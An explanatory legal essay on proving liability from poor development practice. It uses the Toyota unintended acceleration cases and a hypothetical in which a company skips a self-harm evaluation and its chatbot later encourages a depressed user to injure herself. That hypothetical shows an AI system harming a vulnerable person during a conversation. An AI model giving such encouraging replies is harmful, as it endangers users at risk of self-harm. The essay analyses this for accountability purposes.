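# Inferring Fault from Poor Development Practice in AI Accountability

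## What has to be proved, and why AI makes it difficult

Inferring fault from poor development practice means holding a company responsible for a harm because of how it built and tested its product, when nobody can show exactly what went wrong inside it. This lack of proof was a problem before artificial intelligence (AI), including in the litigation over Toyota cars that drivers said had accelerated on their own. AI makes the problem harder to avoid because even the people who build an AI system often cannot explain why it produced a particular output.

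Process evidence concerns how a company designed, built, tested, documented and reviewed a product. Mechanism evidence concerns the specific chain of events inside the product that produced the harm. If a lift falls, the snapped cable with its corroded strand is mechanism evidence, and a maintenance log with six months of missing inspections is process evidence. The difficulty starts when a court has process evidence but nobody can recover the mechanism evidence.

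In a hypothetical case, a company builds a chatbot for general conversation. Its release plan includes an evaluation, a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. In this one, testers would pose as users who talk about hurting themselves, then grade the chatbot's replies. The evaluation would take three weeks and the launch is two weeks away, so a manager cuts it and the company launches on time. Some months later, a user with a history of depression spends a night talking to the chatbot about self-harm, and several of its replies encourage her. She injures herself, survives, and sues. She still has the transcript, and nobody disputes what the chatbot wrote or that the company skipped the evaluation.

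### What the claimant must prove

Her claim falls under tort law, the rules on compensating people for injuries that others wrongfully cause. In the United States she has two main routes, and the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists what she must prove for each. For negligence, she must prove that the company owed her a duty of care, that it breached that duty by failing to take the care the law required, that she suffered damage of a kind the law recognises, and that the breach caused the damage. To prove causation, she must show both that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the connection between them is direct enough to justify liability. The second requirement typically rules out injuries that the company could not reasonably have anticipated.

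Product liability does not require proof of carelessness. The plaintiff must show that a commercial seller sold her a product, that it was defective when sold, that she was injured, and that the defect caused the injury. A defect is a condition that makes the product less safe than the law requires. Whether a chatbot is a "product" remains unsettled in American law. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, finds that most courts have looked at individual design features, while at least one has treated an entire chatbot as a product.

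The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Its definition of a product includes software, and the damage it covers includes medically recognised psychological harm. A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, though the directive contains presumptions that can make this easier.

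The two American routes lie closer together than the labels suggest. As *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) recounts, "strict" product liability has drifted back toward negligence for defects of design and warning, where the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design existed or that the warning was inadequate. Truly strict liability survives for manufacturing defects, in which a single unit departs from its intended design. A chatbot's tendency to answer badly is present in every copy, so a court will probably see it as a matter of design, and a claimant who hoped to avoid an argument about the company's care may end up having it anyway. (Proposals for strict liability for AI would change this.)

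On either route, the claimant must prove each element to the civil standard, which American lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence. A model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, defines this as "more probably true than not true", meaning a probability above 50%. Under the same instruction, jurors weigh all the evidence regardless of which party presented it, so the company's own emails can help prove the case against it.

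The standard is also all or nothing. A claimant who proves her case to a 51% probability recovers in full, while one who reaches only 49% gets nothing. *Differential Etiology* (Sanders, Faigman and colleagues, 2021) points out that most courts have resisted schemes under which a claimant whose risk rose by 25% would recover 25% of her damages. The claimant must also meet the standard on each element separately, so overwhelming proof of breach does not make up for weak proof of causation.

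### General and specific causation

Courts that hear cases about drugs and chemicals split causation into two questions, which Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011) set out in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, a chapter of a manual for American judges. The first, general causation, is whether the agent can cause the disease. The second, specific causation, is whether it caused the disease in a particular individual. For a flawed product, general causation means that a flaw of this kind can produce harm of this kind, and specific causation means that the flaw produced this particular harm.

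Sanders and colleagues illustrate the gap with a case adapted from real litigation. Ms Jones took Lipitor, a cholesterol drug, and developed diabetes several years later. On general causation, her expert could cite animal experiments and comparisons of diabetes rates between people who took such drugs and people who did not. On specific causation, the expert had little to add to those group data, and Ms Jones had several other risk factors: her age, a high body-mass index, a diabetic parent and high blood pressure. Scientists mostly study what effects a cause has, but the court needed to know what had caused Ms Jones's diabetes.

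Sanders and colleagues make an exception for accident investigations, which try to establish what caused a particular event. A good investigation produces mechanism evidence, and a claimant who has it can largely do without the statistics. For example, if investigators find that a lift fell because its cable snapped, the claimant has little need to show how often lifts fall.

Without it, the chatbot user is in roughly the same position as Ms Jones. Even if research shows conclusively that encouraging replies can push a vulnerable person toward self-harm, this user was depressed before she opened the app, and the company will argue that she would have hurt herself anyway.

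### Four uses of process evidence

A claimant or regulator may offer process evidence to prove breach, defect, specific causation, or breach of a process duty. A skipped evaluation carries different weight as evidence of each.

The amended release plan fits most naturally as evidence of breach, because negligence is about conduct and the plan records conduct directly. The company may still reply that other tests covered the same ground, or that careful developers did not run such evaluations at the time. A court can judge both replies without knowing how the model works internally, because they are also about conduct.

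Defect is harder to prove from a skipped evaluation, because testing a product does not in itself change it. Suppose two companies release identical copies of one chatbot, with the same safeguards and warnings, but only one company ran the evaluation beforehand. Either both chatbots are defective or neither is. The skipped evaluation is therefore only indirect evidence of a defect. It makes it more likely that the chatbot was released with a flaw that testing would have caught, but how much more likely has to be established with empirical evidence from outside the release plan. A company may also take all reasonable care and still sell a defective product.

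Specific causation requires the most proof. In negligence, the user has to compare what happened with what would have happened had the company run the evaluation. She has to show that the evaluation would have revealed the problem, that the company would have acted on the result, that the repair would have changed the replies she received that night, and that she would then have come through the night unharmed. Any of these steps can fail, including the first, which looks the safest. Computer Weekly quotes the International AI Safety Report 2026 on an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict how a system will perform in the real world or what risks it will pose. A company could therefore run the evaluation, see the chatbot pass and release it unchanged.

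In product liability, the court compares the chatbot with one free of the defect, so the user need not show what the evaluation would have found or what the company would have done about it. But she must first prove the defect, and she must also connect it to her injury, because a chatbot can have a dangerous flaw that played no part in a given conversation.

A process duty is a legal duty to follow a practice, such as testing or keeping records, that can be breached without any harm. If a statute had required the self-harm evaluation, the release plan would nearly prove the breach by itself, and a regulator could act the day after launch, months before the user's conversation. A finding of breach would not address what caused her injury. Without such a statute, the regulator would have no process duty to enforce, although a jury might still think the omission careless.

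Evidence of the mechanism would close most of these gaps. If an engineer could show which flaw produced the encouraging replies, and that the planned evaluation tested for that flaw, the user would have strong evidence of defect and a good part of what she needs to prove causation. She would still have to deal with her history of depression. But it is hard to find an engineer who can show this for an AI system.

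### Why mechanism evidence is scarce for AI

With conventional software, programmers write the rules that the machine follows, so an investigator can at least read the code and look for a faulty rule. In machine learning, Hilbert explains, the developers supply data and a goal, and the training process computes the rules as a very large set of numbers that no person wrote. Hilbert gives the example of a chatbot, deployed as a health service, that answers a neutral question with dangerous medical misinformation. The causal chain runs through the model's objective, its tendency to make things up and the choice to use it in a high-risk setting, but the error does not trace to any specific parameter or configuration decision.

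Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover the rules afterwards by identifying the internal computations behind a behaviour. A court could not yet rely on their work in a case like this one. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, finds that most detailed analyses concern small models, narrow tasks or synthetic benchmarks. It also finds that explaining a behaviour in GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by current standards, is still far from explaining safety-relevant behaviour in the largest systems. According to the review, researchers can get strong causal evidence from activation patching, in which they replace some of a model's internal values and see whether the output changes. This takes a lot of computation, and the faster alternatives are often more approximate.

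Conversations make a model's behaviour even harder to explain. Most successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, according to *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), and a night-long conversation about self-harm is very different from such a task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that interactions across long stretches of generated text are hard to isolate, and that an analysis may find one genuine causal pathway while missing others. Defence counsel would surely ask about the others. The same work describes these problems as open challenges rather than fundamental barriers, so explanations may become easier to obtain, and a legal rule that assumes nobody can look inside a model could soon be outdated.

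The user's expert may not be able to reproduce a chatbot's reply by running the conversation again. A chatbot composes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and usually draws each token at random from the likely candidates. Engineers can turn off this randomness by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, so that the software always takes the likeliest token. Even then, *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports, identical requests do not always get identical replies. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) relays an explanation from the company Thinking Machines Lab. The server processes each request in a batch with other people's, and the size of the batch, which depends partly on how many people are using the service, can change the order in which the chip adds up its numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order can shift the totals slightly. When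 two candidate tokens are nearly tied, a slight shift can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the reply can then be completely different.

The effects are not always small. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites repeated runs of the same tests at temperature zero in which accuracy varied by double-digit percentages. Engineers can suppress much of this variation. In *Same Request, Different Answer*, requests produced identical outputs when they were sent one at a time with the server's store of earlier computations turned off. But those are laboratory conditions, and the user's conversation took place on a busy public service. Her expert can replay the conversation a thousand times and count the harmful replies. The count would be good evidence of a defect, but it would not identify the flaw at work that night. On specific causation, she would be left with group data, as Ms Jones was.

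Hilbert thinks the randomness of a language model's output matters less than it seems. Hilbert compares the model to a die with astronomically many sides, and argues that the company chose how to make the die, even though it didn't choose how it landed, and should answer for the risks it knew or should have known were in the design. This seems right for breach and defect. It helps less with proving specific causation, because a carefully made model might have produced the same output.

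The model may also be gone by the time anyone wants to examine it. *Stochastic CHAOS* notes that providers may silently put a new version behind the same model name. Providers also retire old models. A claimant who sues a year after her injury may find that the model she talked to is no longer running anywhere, and unless the company kept a copy, no expert can test it.

The claimant therefore depends on the company for nearly everything she needs to prove her case. In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) write that developers typically have the model, the data, the documentation, the logs, the expertise, the computing power and the infrastructure to use it, while claimants lack them. They describe a Catch-22 in which a claimant cannot justify a request for access without information that only access would provide. In 21 of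 the 24 criminal and other proceedings they surveyed over TrueAllele, a program that interprets DNA samples, courts declined to order disclosure of its source code.

In one of the exceptions, *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court granted access to TrueAllele's code after the defence pointed to FST, a similar program. An audit of FST's code had exposed a design choice that was not apparent from its documentation and was later shown to overstate the likelihood of guilt. The auditors had the code only because a judge in an earlier case had ordered its release. FST is a reason to be wary of accepting good documentation in place of an examination of the product.

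The company also holds the process evidence, and Cen and colleagues observe that developers guard documentation especially closely because it reveals so much. But this evidence is much easier to examine than the model itself. Once a court orders the chatbot company to hand over its release plan, the user's lawyer can read the deleted line without a data centre or a team of interpretability researchers. Cen and colleagues argue that courts can often substitute one form of access for another, for instance by accepting fuller documentation and the means to run systematic tests when a company will not open its model to inspection.

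## The Toyota unintended acceleration cases

In October 2013 two American courts had to decide how far process evidence could make up for missing mechanism evidence. Each case concerned the crash of a 2005 Toyota Camry whose driver said it had sped up and would not stop. No expert in either case could identify the responsible software fault with certainty, or prove that there had been one. A federal judge in California barred the experts from telling jurors that software defects had caused the crash, but ruled that a jury could still find against Toyota. In Oklahoma an expert named a probable cause of the crash, and the jury found against the company.

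### Complaints, recalls and the NASA investigation

In an older car, a cable runs from the accelerator pedal to the throttle, the valve that controls the engine's power by regulating how much air enters it. The Camry had an electronic throttle instead, in which sensors measured the pedal's position and a computer calculated how far to open the valve. In 2009 and 2010 Toyota recalled millions of vehicles because the pedal could stick or be trapped by a floor mat. Neither problem involved the electronics, but some drivers and their lawyers also suspected the software.

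Complaint counts depend on what drivers choose to report, so they could not show whether the complaints were right. Judge Selna (2013), in *In re Toyota Motor Corp. Unintended Acceleration Marketing*, cites an internal Toyota email reporting that a keyword search of customer complaints for "unintentional acceleration" returned about 60,000 results. The email's author thought that most of them concerned a different problem with the Camry. The District Court of Oklahoma County's *Transcript of Afternoon Trial Proceedings* (2013) shows that both sides also used complaint figures at the Oklahoma trial. Toyota's lawyer presented an analysis by Paul Fischbeck of Carnegie Mellon University, in which complaints fell back to their old level once the publicity died down in spring 2010. The plaintiffs' lawyer countered that the president of Toyota's American sales company had testified to a 400% increase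 in unintended acceleration events in Camrys when Toyota introduced the electronic throttle.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, brought in NASA engineers to examine the electronics. The two agencies reported their findings in February 2011. *Embedded Expert* (2013) quotes Ray LaHood, then transportation secretary, announcing the result: "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas. Period."

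NASA's own conclusion was narrower. Its engineers had not found a reproducible electronic fault that would produce the reported acceleration, but they cautioned that this did not rule out the electronics as a cause. They said the car had several independent safety features that guarded against large throttle openings from single failures and some double ones. They also checked the code against 35 rules from MISRA-C, a voluntary motor-industry standard for writing safer C programs, and counted 7,134 violations. So by early 2011 there was already considerable evidence of poor development practice at Toyota, but no one had identified an electronic fault that explained the reported acceleration.

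NASA's failure to find a fault is weaker evidence that the software was sound if its engineers had incomplete or incorrect information. In *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, the slides he showed the Oklahoma jury as an expert for the plaintiffs, Michael Barr alleged that NASA lacked the code for a second chip that monitored the main one, and that it wrongly believed the main chip's memory had hardware protection against errors. He also said Toyota had told NASA that the stack, the memory that holds a program's temporary working data, was at most 41% full. Barr calculated 94%, which left far less room before the data overflowed and overwrote something else. These are one side's claims, but if they are right, NASA underestimated how easily the software could go wrong.

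### St. John: a defect that nobody could identify

On 15 April 2009, Ida Starr St. John was waiting at a stop sign outside a school. She testified that when she took her foot off the brake, her Camry shot forward, and that braking did not slow it. The car crossed the school grounds, hit a tree and struck a brick column at the gymnasium entrance. Toyota said she had pressed the accelerator by mistake. She died in 2012, and her executor pursued the claim under Georgia law.

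On 7 October 2013, Selna, who was handling the federal lawsuits over unintended acceleration, ruled on which experts could testify and whether to grant Toyota summary judgment. Summary judgment ends a claim before trial when no reasonable jury could find for the other side.

Selna admitted the process evidence as evidence of defect. Georgia courts judge a design by weighing its risks against its usefulness and the burden of making it safer, and they ask whether the manufacturer acted reasonably in choosing it. What Toyota could have done differently when it designed the software was therefore relevant. Selna allowed one expert, Nigel Jones, to testify that Toyota had failed to adopt and enforce a suitable coding standard, and another, Steven Loudon, to criticise the whole development process. He rejected Toyota's objection that Loudon had not tied his criticisms to any cause of the crash.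 He also held that Toyota could raise the voluntary nature of the coding standards in cross-examination, but that it was not a reason to exclude the evidence.

A broken coding rule, like a skipped evaluation, is only indirect evidence of a defect, but this is less of an obstacle under Georgia's test, which also considers the manufacturer's conduct. In this case, the jury could treat evidence about the quality of Toyota's design work as a reason to hold the company liable for the design only under the design defect claim. Selna dismissed the negligence claim because Georgia does not recognise a separate claim for negligent design and the executor had dropped the allegation of a manufacturing defect.

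Selna was much stricter on causation. The experts had reliably identified many factors that could have caused the collision, alone or in combination. But without a more specific defect, he found the connection "too tenuous" for any of them to testify that software had caused it. He barred Loudon from telling the jury that the crash would probably not have happened had Toyota followed E-Gas, a set of safety standards for electronic throttles. A claimant who relies on poor practice to prove specific causation needs that kind of opinion, and Selna would not allow it from a witness who could not say what had gone wrong. He let Barr explain that a program in the car's computer might stop running, with unpredictable results. But he barred Barr's main theory, that the failure of one particular program freezes the throttle in its current position, because Mrs St. John's car had been standing still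 with the throttle at idle.

Another expert, Carl Muckenhirn, had found a "full-throttle bug" in the code, which was the nearest thing to mechanism evidence in the case. He said that under a particular set of circumstances it would reset the throttle from its idle angle of about 6.5 degrees to 84 degrees, which is wide open. Muckenhirn accepted that this theory was testable, but nobody had tested it, apparently because the experts found the bug too late, and Selna barred all of them from mentioning it.

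Selna was more lenient with the vaguer theories because he accepted that nobody could test them. The engine computer ran 24 programs, and each could be running or dead, which gives 2^24, or about 16.8 million, possible combinations. What the car did next would also depend on its state at the time and on the driver's reaction. Selna wrote that the experts "cannot be faulted for failing to test the untestable". The distinction is reasonable as a rule about scientific evidence, but it had an odd effect here. The jury could hear that memory corruption might do almost anything, but not about the one bug that an expert had traced to an open throttle.

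It would also work differently for a chatbot. A court that followed Selna could exclude an expert's theory about the chatbot's behaviour if the expert could have tested it by replaying the conversation but did not.

### The missing failure log and the driver's testimony

Selna refused summary judgment on the design claim even without an expert opinion on causation. Much of his reasoning depended on the absence of any record of software failures. The Camry's crash recorder put its speed at impact at 44 to 48 miles per hour, but Toyota's engineers had not designed the engine computer to log software failures. Jones complained that Toyota then treated the lack of proof of a failure as evidence that the software had worked.

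Selna agreed that this was not enough. He reasoned that a computer record showing no failures would have supported Toyota, but the computer did not track its own failures, so the lack of evidence was "merely inconclusive". He compared the case to one in which a Georgia court let a driver rely on circumstantial evidence after a tyre blowout destroyed the part of the tyre that might have shown the defect. No published Georgia decision had extended this approach to design defects, and Toyota cited contrary cases, including *Justice v. Ford* and decisions rejecting the "malfunction doctrine". Selna predicted that Georgia's highest court would extend the approach on these facts.

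The remaining question was which pedal Mrs St. John had pressed. Toyota argued that the claim had to fail because the executor's experts could not rule out driver error. Selna replied that it was for jurors to decide whether they believed her. If they did, he wrote, their finding would establish that the car had malfunctioned, because it would eliminate the only competing explanation.

Toyota also argued that its fail-safes would have closed the throttle as soon as Mrs St. John braked. Selna thought a jury could doubt this for two reasons. The signals from the accelerator pedal and throttle sensors all passed through a single converter, so one failure could corrupt readings that were meant to be checked against each other. And in the failure Barr described, a driver whose foot was on the brake pedal would have had to release the pedal completely for about a fifth of a second before the fail-safe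 acted. No one had questioned Mrs St. John about her braking in that much detail before she died.

Much therefore depended on one driver's memory. People who press the wrong pedal usually believe they are pressing the brake, so a sincere witness may still be mistaken. Selna accepted that the failure to identify a specific cause weakened much of the expert evidence and left it open to challenge at trial. He ruled only on what a reasonable jury could infer, so a jury remained free to reject the inference.

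### Bookout: Koopman's evidence on design and process

The Oklahoma case began with a crash on 20 September 2007. Jean Bookout was leaving a highway near Eufaula when, by her account, her Camry would not stop. She was injured, and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. Bookout and Schwarz's family sued Toyota, and the case reached a jury in October 2013.

Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, testified for the plaintiffs in the District Court of Oklahoma County four days after Selna's ruling. He told the jury that there were defects in the design of the throttle system, in Toyota's process for developing it, and in the company's safety culture, meaning how seriously staff and managers took safety.

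His criticism of the design did not depend on how Toyota had developed it. He said a safe system has two independent computers that check each other, so that no single fault can cause a disaster. The Camry had two chips, but they shared too much, including the converter that Selna had discussed. Some of the fail-safes also ran on the same processor as the calculations they were meant to check.

Koopman compared Toyota's development practice with guidelines published in 1995 by MISRA, the industry body behind the MISRA-C coding rules. The guidelines called for a high "integrity level", a grade of rigour in development, for any system that could kill people. Koopman held that Toyota should follow these guidelines or something as good, and he had found no sign that it did. Toyota's code reviews were informal and covered only some of the code. Barr had counted 81,514 violations of MISRA-C, using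 a fuller set of rules than NASA had. Koopman estimated the number of bugs from that count, using a ratio from a Toyota engineer's paper. A Toyota document from 2007 marked several kinds of software check with the words "no knowledge at Toyota".

He based his view of the safety culture partly on the testimony of a Toyota employee who investigated customers' reports of unintended acceleration. The employee had testified that he did not consider software a possible cause, because the fail-safes ruled it out. This is stronger evidence than a count of broken coding rules because it bears on the reliability of the company's own investigations, since an investigator who excludes software from the start will not find a software fault.

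Koopman also argued that testing could not make up for a weak process. He estimated that Toyota had tested its vehicles for roughly a million hours. If the company sold 400,000 Camrys in a year and each was driven for an hour a day, those cars would run for about 145 million hours a year. A fault that occurs once in 20 million hours would probably never appear in the tests, but would occur about seven times a year on the road. On this argument, careful engineering is the only protection against rare faults, though the argument does not show that one occurred in any particular car.

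Under questioning by Toyota's lawyer, Randolph Bibb, Koopman agreed that he was not offering an opinion that the throttle system had caused Bookout's crash. He thought it was a possible cause but had not concluded that it was more likely than not the cause. He could not trace the crash to any violation of a MISRA guideline, though he added that he had not tried to. He had not inspected the car, and he had never seen Toyota's source code, because Toyota had opposed his access and Selna had refused it. He relied on summaries by NASA and Barr. He did not know whether any other 2005 car had the independent converter that he considered essential. A Toyota witness had testified that only five carmakers complied with MISRA's coding rules at the time, which makes the violations look more like ordinary industry practice than carelessness.

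When the plaintiffs' lawyer questioned him again, Koopman said that nothing he had read about the accident ruled out a software or hardware fault, and that other witnesses would address causation. Toyota asked Judge Patricia Parrish to strike his testimony because he could not connect any defect to the crash, but she refused. As in St. John, an expert could help prove one part of the case without proving the rest.

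### A standard published after the car was built

The lawyers argued at the bench about ISO 26262, a safety standard for the electronics in cars that Koopman had included in a chart on his slides. Bibb objected that the standard did not come into effect until November 2011, six years after Toyota built Bookout's Camry. The plaintiffs' lawyers answered that drafts had existed earlier, that Toyota had sat on the committee, and that a Toyota document from 2005 proved it. Bibb said that a draft of a law is not a law, and Toyota's lawyers said that they had never seen an English version of the document, which was in Japanese.

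Parrish had already deferred ruling on the question until she saw evidence that Toyota knew of the drafts. She told the plaintiffs to stop using the chart. Koopman then described the older standards without mentioning ISO 26262. He could still refer to IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics from the 1990s that Toyota had not objected to.

Under Parrish's approach, a draft of the standard might have been admitted to show what Toyota knew, but the published version could not simply be used to judge what the company should have done in 2005. Otherwise, the jury might have held Toyota to expectations that the industry had not yet adopted. The same problem will arise often with AI, where developers' ideas of adequate testing change within months.

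### Barr's theory: the death of Task X

Barr supplied the opinion on causation that Koopman did not have. He and his colleagues had spent about 18 months with Toyota's source code, in a secure room in Maryland. His theory concerned one of the 24 programs, or tasks, on the engine computer, which the lawyers and experts referred to only as Task X. It ran as follows:

1. Task X read the accelerator pedal and worked out how far to open the throttle, updating the figure every 8 milliseconds. It stored the result in memory, where a separate task picked it up and moved the throttle.
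2. The operating system kept a list of which tasks to run, with one bit (a 0 or a 1) for each. A software bug or a random hardware fault could flip the bit for Task X, and Task X would stop. Engineers call this task death. Toyota had protected many important values by keeping a second copy, but it had not protected this list or the stored throttle angle.
3. The other task went on using the last stored angle, so the throttle stayed open and the accelerator pedal had no effect.
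4. Most of the fail-safes stopped too, because they were part of Task X. The "watchdog", which should restart a computer when its software stops working, could not detect the death of most tasks.
5. One protection remained, on the monitor chip. If the driver pressed or released the brake after Task X died, this "brake echo check" noticed about a fifth of a second later that the main computer had not responded, and it closed the throttle. But if the driver already had a foot on the brake when the task died, even lightly, the check did nothing until the foot came off completely.
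6. Meanwhile the brakes grew weaker. Their power assistance depends on a vacuum from the engine, which an open throttle reduces and repeated pumping uses up. A driver who pumped the pedal without ever quite releasing it would have had poor brakes and no fail-safe.
7. Restarting the car cleared the fault and left no trace.

Loudon's tests on real cars supported parts of this sequence. In one test, the car accelerated from a set speed of 68 miles per hour to more than 90 over about 30 seconds, during which no fail-safe acted. In another, the driver was pressing the brake lightly when the task died, and the fail-safe acted only after the driver's foot came off the pedal. Because the testers killed the task deliberately, the tests showed what would happen if it died, which is evidence of general causation. They did not show that the task had ever died by itself on the road.

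Barr connected this to Bookout's crash by elimination. Inspections of the car had found no mechanical problem, and photographs showed no floor mat trapping the pedal. According to testimony, an alert driver had been using the brakes. McCort, an accident reconstructionist, thought the car should have stopped in a shorter distance if the throttle had been closed. Barr concluded that the undetected death of Task X was more likely than not, though he could not identify with certainty the software defect that had caused it.

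The plaintiffs also relied on skid marks on the exit ramp, which they attributed to the parking brake. The marks suggest that Bookout was trying to stop, but they do not show which pedal she was pressing, since a driver who mistook the accelerator for the brake might well pull the parking brake too. Similarly, the stopping distance may show that the throttle was open, but not whether her foot or a software fault opened it. The testimony that she was braking did more to distinguish a software fault from pedal error.

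*Toyota's killer firmware* (Dunn, 2013) dates the jury's verdict against Toyota to 24 October 2013. According to Safety Research & Strategies, a consultancy critical of Toyota, the jurors awarded $3 million and found that the company had acted with "reckless disregard" (account reproduced in Mecrisp-Stellaris Folkdoc's *Critical Systems*). That finding allowed them to consider punitive damages, which punish a defendant, in addition to compensation. Toyota settled within hours, before they could do so, and no appeal court reviewed Barr's opinion.

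### Cummings's critique

In *Why every embedded software developer should care about the Toyota verdict*, Cummings (2017) warned other engineers that their work could face the same "highly questionable accusations". He had published a detailed critique of Barr's theory in December 2016, after reading Barr's testimony and slides. He had earlier written about the possibility that software was to blame, and had expected to find a convincing case. He had not seen Toyota's code, and several carmakers have hired his company since the review. Koopman and Barr were working for the plaintiffs.

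Part of the critique applies to any case built on process evidence. Nearly all substantial software has bugs, and programs can be written in so many ways that an expert can always find something to criticise, sometimes by subjective standards. A jury that hears a long list of faults may conclude that the software probably caused the accident, even if none of the faults contributed to it.

Cummings also thought that the trial evidence did not support the death of Task X as the cause, and he treated the brake echo check as central to the theory. If Task X had died while Bookout's foot was off the brake, the throttle might well have been open, but when she braked, the check would have closed it in about a fifth of a second, and the brakes would have stopped the car. Koopman conceded that this had happened every time in tests where the driver pressed the brake after the task died.

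If her foot was already on the brake when Task X stopped running, the check would not have acted. But she would presumably have taken her foot off the accelerator before braking, and Task X, which updated the throttle every 8 milliseconds, would have had ample time to bring the throttle back toward idle before the task stopped. The throttle would then have frozen almost closed, so the theory requires something else to have opened it.

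One possible answer, from Barr's slides, is that the corruption that killed Task X could also have changed the stored throttle angle, which was unprotected. He compared memory corruption to a ricocheting bullet. Corruption that does both is less likely than the death of the task alone, and the tests in which engineers simply killed the task do not show how often it would happen. This answer also makes the theory harder to refute, since corruption that can do anything is consistent with almost any accident. The objection does not prove that Bookout pressed the wrong pedal, but it means that the "more likely than not" conclusion rested much more on Barr's elimination of other causes than on the tests.

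### What process evidence replaced

In St. John, process evidence and the experts' evidence about the design together allowed a jury to infer that the software contained some flaw capable of opening the throttle, although nobody could identify it. The claim still needed evidence that the car had malfunctioned, which came from Mrs St. John. If the jurors had disbelieved her, the claim would have failed however many coding violations there were. The process evidence also did not serve as expert proof of specific causation. The jury would have had to infer the cause from her testimony and the lack of any other explanation, and the missing failure log was the reason for not requiring more.

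In Bookout, evidence of poor development practice did less to replace evidence of what caused the crash than the verdict might suggest. The plaintiffs would still have had Barr's account of how the crash happened without Koopman's testimony about Toyota's standards and culture. Koopman called the software unsafe but declined to say that it had probably caused the crash, so his testimony alone would not have given them such an account. The evidence of poor practice made it more believable that the code contained serious bugs, and it is the natural basis for a finding of reckless disregard. But juries do not give reasons, so nobody can say how much it influenced this jury's decision on causation.

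Unlike either driver, the user in the chatbot example does not need a jury to believe her memory, because her transcript proves what the chatbot wrote. But she would find it harder to prove what caused her injury. Once a jury accepted that a Camry had accelerated by itself into a wall or an embankment, nobody would seriously dispute what had injured the people inside. The chatbot's replies could injure the user only through her own actions, so the company could still dispute that the replies caused her injury.

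## Why software standards judge the process, and whether process predicts failure

Safety standards for software mostly specify how engineers should develop it, because nobody can test a program for long enough to show that it almost never fails. Koopman gave the Oklahoma jury a short version of this argument, which two NASA researchers had set out in detail in 1993. But a court that treats departures from a standard as evidence of a defect also needs to know whether software developed without the recommended practices is more likely to fail. There is little research on that question, and much of it is discouraging.

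### Why testing cannot show that failures are very rare

Engineers can measure reliability by running a product under realistic conditions and counting its failures. Suppose a program fails at random, at an average rate of λ failures per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is then e^(−λT).

To be 95% confident that a program's true failure rate is below a target λ, engineers must run it without a failure for a time T, long enough that a program failing at rate λ would have only a 5% chance of running that long without one. Setting e^(−λT) to 0.05 gives T ≈ 3/λ. A target of one failure in a billion hours therefore requires about three billion failure-free hours, which would take one computer running day and night about 340,000 years and 10,000 computers about 34 years.

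Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, used a stricter target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during ten hours of operation, or an average of about ten billion hours between failures. They calculated that testers should expect to wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. They added that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies because such systems are so expensive.

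A popular product accumulates hours of use much faster once it is on sale. A million cars driven for an hour a day would pass three billion hours in a little over eight years. But as Bagnara (2014) points out in *On the Toyota UA Case and the Redefinition of Product Liability*, the owners would then be doing the testing.

Butler and Finelli also considered ways to reduce the amount of testing needed. Engineers can fix each bug as they find it, plot how fast the failure rate falls, and extend the line. In one experimental program, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. On that trend, the engineers would have had to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the last of them would have taken about 340,000 years, because the remaining bugs cause failures less and less often.

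Another approach is to have separate teams write the same program and let the versions outvote one another. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, they will fail together only about once in ten billion hours. Butler and Finelli objected that nobody can assume this independence, because different programmers may make the same mistake. An experiment to show that they don't would need as much testing as before.

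These arguments apply only to very rare failures. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* finds that engineers can scientifically justify only relatively modest levels of reliability, but modest levels are enough for many products. Ashmore's *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) argues that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case. It adds that developers who merely follow a standard when they could measure reliability may miss chances to reduce risk.

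Many chatbot failures are common enough to measure. By the same formula, 30,000 test conversations about self-harm without one harmful reply would give 95% confidence that the rate in such conversations is below one in 10,000. A company can run that many automatically. The result is reliable only if the test conversations resemble real ones and the grading is accurate. A service with 100 million conversations a day could still fail daily in a way too rare for any practical test to catch. But a company that skipped its self-harm evaluation cannot excuse itself by saying that testing would have been hopeless, as a carmaker might about a one-in-a-billion fault.

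### How integrity levels work

Since engineers could not measure whether critical software was safe enough, they wrote standards that tie the rigour of development to the harm a failure could do. Koopman (2014), in *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety*, lists eight standards of this type, for fields including railways, medical devices and spacecraft. Engineers grade the hazard first and then apply the practices listed for that grade. The grades have different names and depend on slightly different things:

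| Standard | Field | Grades, from least to most demanding | Main basis for the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISRA guidelines | Cars | SIL 1 to SIL 4 | How well a driver could control the car after a failure |
| IEC 61508 | Industrial equipment | SIL 1 to SIL 4 | How much the safety function must reduce the risk |
| DO-178C | Aircraft | Level D to Level A | How badly a failure could affect the aircraft and the people aboard |
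| ISO 26262 | Cars | ASIL A to ASIL D | Severity of injury, how often the situation arises, and how well the driver could control it |

SIL stands for safety integrity level, and ASIL is the automotive version. Under ISO 26262, engineers assessing a throttle that might open by itself on a busy road would probably give the hazard the highest score for severity, because people could die, and for exposure, because cars are often on busy roads. The hazard would be ASIL D if they also judged that few drivers could regain control, and a lower grade if they thought most could. The standard's tables then show which design, review and testing methods it recommends for that grade, and how strongly.

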